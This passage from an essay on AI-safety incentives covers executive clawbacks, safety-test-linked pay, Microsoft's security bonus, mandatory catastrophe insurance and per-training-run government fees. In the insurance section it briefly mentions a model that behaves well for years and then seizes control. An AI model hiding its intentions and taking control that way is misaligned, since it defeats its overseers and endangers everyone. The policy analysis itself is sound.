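These remedies assume that after the harm there will still be a company, a court and something of value to recover. For example, suppose an executive can either rush a launch and receive a bonus of 10 or test for longer and receive 9. The rushed launch has a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of a near miss, meaning a serious accident that people survive but that could have been far worse. Longer testing lowers those chances to 1% and 4%. The table shows what each bonus is worth to her on average if she saves it, leaving out the value of her own life.

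| When the company takes the bonus back | Rushed launch | Careful launch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.5 | 8.91 |
| After a catastrophe | 9.5 | 8.91 |
| After a near miss | 7.5 | 8.55 |

The first two rows are identical because a catastrophe makes the bonus worthless with or without a clawback. The rows would still be identical if she spent the money at once. The rushed bonus would then be worth 10 to her under either contract, since nobody could make her repay it after a catastrophe. Only the near-miss clawback gives her a reason to choose the careful launch.

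Delaying a bonus gives its recipient slightly more to lose from extinction than a clawback does, because she can't spend the money beforehand. But if she would have saved it anyway, the delay makes no difference. Like cash pay, inside debt removes the gain from a rising share price but adds nothing to what its owner would lose in a catastrophe.

### Near misses and safety tests

The near-miss clawback worked in the example because rushing made both kinds of accident more likely. If the chance of a near miss were 4% whether or not she rushed, her bonus for rushing would be worth 9.1 with the clawback, and she would rush. A company that expects a catastrophe without smaller accidents first can't rely on this design.

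The bank rules already contain something similar. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* strongly encourages banks to link bonuses to failures of risk management as well as to success. A bank can discover such a failure before it loses money, just as an AI company can discover that a team skipped a safety test before anyone gets hurt.

Courts could apply the same idea to whole companies. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for accidents that suggest a company was also risking a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. On average, the practice causes $10 million of harm through the accident and $100 million through the disaster. If the company will pay only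 for the accident, the court would have to charge it $1.1 billion, 11 times the accident's cost, to make it take both dangers into account.

If the chance of the disaster were really 0.1%, the right charge would be $10.1 billion. A jury would have very little evidence for choosing between these figures. Trout (2024) makes this criticism in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* and adds that such damages might violate the US constitution's guarantee of due process. He also suspects that companies would find hiring good lawyers a safer investment than funding good safety research.

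A clawback for near misses gives people a reason to hide them. An executive who reports one loses her bonus of 10. If she has a 30% chance of being caught hiding it, the penalty for hiding would have to be more than 33 to make reporting the better choice financially. The clawback could also affect her beliefs by giving her a motive to decide that an alarming incident was a harmless bug.

Aviation regulators deal with this partly by protecting the person who reports. American pilots who tell NASA about an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine. An AI company could protect, or even reward, the engineer who reports a near miss and still cut the bonuses of the executives responsible for the launch. The executives might then pressure the engineer, so the reports would need to go to someone they don't control.

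Pay linked to safety tests has a similar weakness. If a bonus depends on a model passing 100 known tests, its developers can train it to pass those 100 without making it safer in other situations. They could also choose easy tests or run fewer. Outside testers could keep their questions secret and change them for each model. The company could also reward staff for problems they find before release and cut their pay for problems that others find afterwards. Staff would then benefit from running a test that the model failed, provided they delayed the launch.

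### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft, which develops AI models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, has tied some executive pay to cybersecurity. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Congress in June 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on their cybersecurity work, which a board committee assesses.

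The measure is a judgment, not a count of incidents, so executives can't improve their score just by recording fewer attacks. But a board that gets on well with its executives may score them generously.

The amounts are also small compared with the shares. Before the new rule took effect, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay for the year was still about $79 million, most of it in shares, so the cut reduced his pay by roughly 7%.

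Microsoft's bonus covers protection against hackers, not whether an AI model is safe to release. Stopping someone from stealing a dangerous model could prevent a disaster, but an executive with a perfect security record could still release a dangerous model herself. A company could use the same design for AI safety by having directors who own no shares judge how its leaders responded to test failures and near misses. But the bonus would have to be far larger than Microsoft's to influence a founder with $20 billion in shares.

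### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that expects to pay if there is a disaster charges a yearly premium, inspects the company, and may refuse coverage until the company becomes safer. But an insured company may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance reduces risk only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect.

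*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that regulation by insurance could work for the most advanced AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the study. He doesn't think the main problem is that AI companies would be unable to pay for the harm they cause. He thought a $20 billion claim could bankrupt many AI start-ups in 2025, but not the largest technology companies. Anthropic, which he treated as a borderline case, has since built up more than enough cash to pay such a claim.

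He thinks the larger problems are the race for customers, founders' overconfidence and managers who expect to leave before a rare disaster happens. A premium addresses the last problem directly because managers must pay it this year. An insurer that owns no AI shares may also estimate the danger more soberly than a founder whose wealth depends on the answer.

The law's effect would depend on its details. Trout expects that if it required many AI companies to buy, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest companies would meet the requirement through "captives", insurance companies that they own, and would face no outside pressure.

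He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, each with about $2 billion or more of cover for a short list of catastrophic risks. The policies couldn't exclude biological attacks or power grid failures, and developers couldn't meet the requirement with captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Since few insurers would offer such a policy, he suggests that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover together.

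The nuclear industry has precedents for both. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges the safer ones less. Members of a mutual insurer also have a reason to watch one another, because each pays for the others' accidents.

The premium alone would probably not slow an AI company down. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If safer testing halved the premium, the company would save half a day's revenue, but its shareholders could lose far more from a delay. An insurer would have much more influence if the company legally needed its approval to train or release a model.

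Insurers also have limited liability. An insurer that has sold a $2 billion policy pays $2 billion whether the disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, and nothing after human extinction. It would therefore value a precaution that halved the chance of a $2 billion accident more than one that halved a smaller chance of extinction. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but argues that preventing smaller disasters should also reduce the risk of the largest ones, to the extent that they share causes. The near-miss clawback depends on the same assumption. An insurer would have little reason to look for a model that behaves well for years and then seizes control.

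A mutual insurer owned by the AI companies might borrow some of their engineers to help price the companies' risks. These engineers would know the technology better than anyone else, but many would also own shares in the companies they were assessing.

Critics doubt that insurers could set accurate premiums for something so new. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell which companies have good security. Trout replies that insurers can still require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they insist on a second step at login. Insurers can also charge more to companies that operate at larger scale, which at least discourages them from expanding the riskiest activity too fast.

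The historical record supports each side on different kinds of risk. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers had charged enough that claims for the year came to only 32% of the premiums they had earned. But neither insurers nor governments foresaw the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long lockdowns during COVID-19. People have at least imagined an AI catastrophe, though there are no past losses from which to price the risk.

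Trout doesn't want a lack of insurance to halt AI development, so if every insurer refused to cover a new model at any price, he would see a market failure that the government should fix. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% might think the insurers were right to refuse.

### Government indemnity

A government could also charge for the risk directly. Under a scheme Trout proposed in 2024, anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely those disasters were.

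If the experts gave a training run a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. A developer that persuaded them the chance was only 0.05% would save $500 million, so it would have a strong reason to do research that could convince them. Under older US rules, by contrast, nuclear power stations paid fees based only on their maximum output, so running a plant more safely didn't reduce its fee.

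The government can't compensate anyone after extinction either, but the developer pays the fee before training begins. The fee therefore works like a tax on risk, and would discourage a risky training run even if the promised cover were worthless. The government would spend the money on safety research, giving the most to projects that several developers had also chosen to support.

The survey would include AI developers because they know things outsiders don't, but they would also want a low fee. Trout would leave out a company's own answers when setting its fee, make sure most respondents were independent, and reward honest answers with the Bayesian truth serum. These measures could discourage lying but wouldn't correct sincere wishful thinking.

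The experts' disagreements would matter most for extinction, because the possible harm is so large. At the official value of $10 million per life, the deaths of about 340 million Americans alone would cost $3,400 trillion. A training run with a 1% chance of causing extinction would therefore carry a fee of $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. The fee would fall to $1 billion only if the chance were about one in 3.4 million.

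Experts' estimates of the risk from a single training run might vary as widely as their estimates of the overall risk, and the government would have to decide whose to use. Depending on that choice, the fee would range from a minor business expense to an amount so large that no company could afford to train the model.
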